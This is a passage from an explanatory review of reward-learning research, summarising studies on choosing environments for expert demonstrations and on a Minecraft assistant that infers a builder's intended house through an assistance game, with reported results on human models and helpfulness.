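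An observer can also choose the environments in which to watch an expert. Villin and colleagues point out that changing a driving simulator's road conditions is easy, while each demonstration takes a skilled person's time. They first cycle through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the rewards, then request demonstrations wherever they expect to learn most. In simulations, their method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to infer rewards that transferred equally well.

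Sometimes asking questions takes longer than doing the task. Laidlaw and colleagues study people building houses in the video game Minecraft with an assistant that doesn't know what the finished house should look like. They treat this as an *assistance game*, in which a person and an assistant share a reward function but only the person knows it at the start. If all of the more than 10^400 possible houses were equally likely, identifying the right one would take over 1,300 perfect yes/no answers. Their simulated builder takes only about 245 actions when working on a house alone.

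The assistant instead learns by watching the person build. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. During training, a search uses these predictions to choose helpful actions. Corrections can be very informative. For example, if the assistant builds the walls too high and the person breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant infers the right height and removes the others.

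The training requires a model of how people build, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. A model that resembled Boltzmann rationality predicted individual actions poorly and finished 99% of the house in ten minutes, whereas real people finished 80%. A network that imitated recordings of only 18 building sessions by five people predicted their actions much better but finished 41% of the house, because its small errors accumulated. A model that combined imitation with planning finished 75% and predicted actions almost as well as the network.

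With that combined model as the builder, the assistant reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179 and built about a quarter of the house. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human helper. With its help, they also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. In an earlier test with simulated builders, switching off the search after training made no difference, so most of the computing can be done before anyone uses the assistant. Every player received a blueprint of the house to build, so the assistant never had to work out whether a player really wanted that house.
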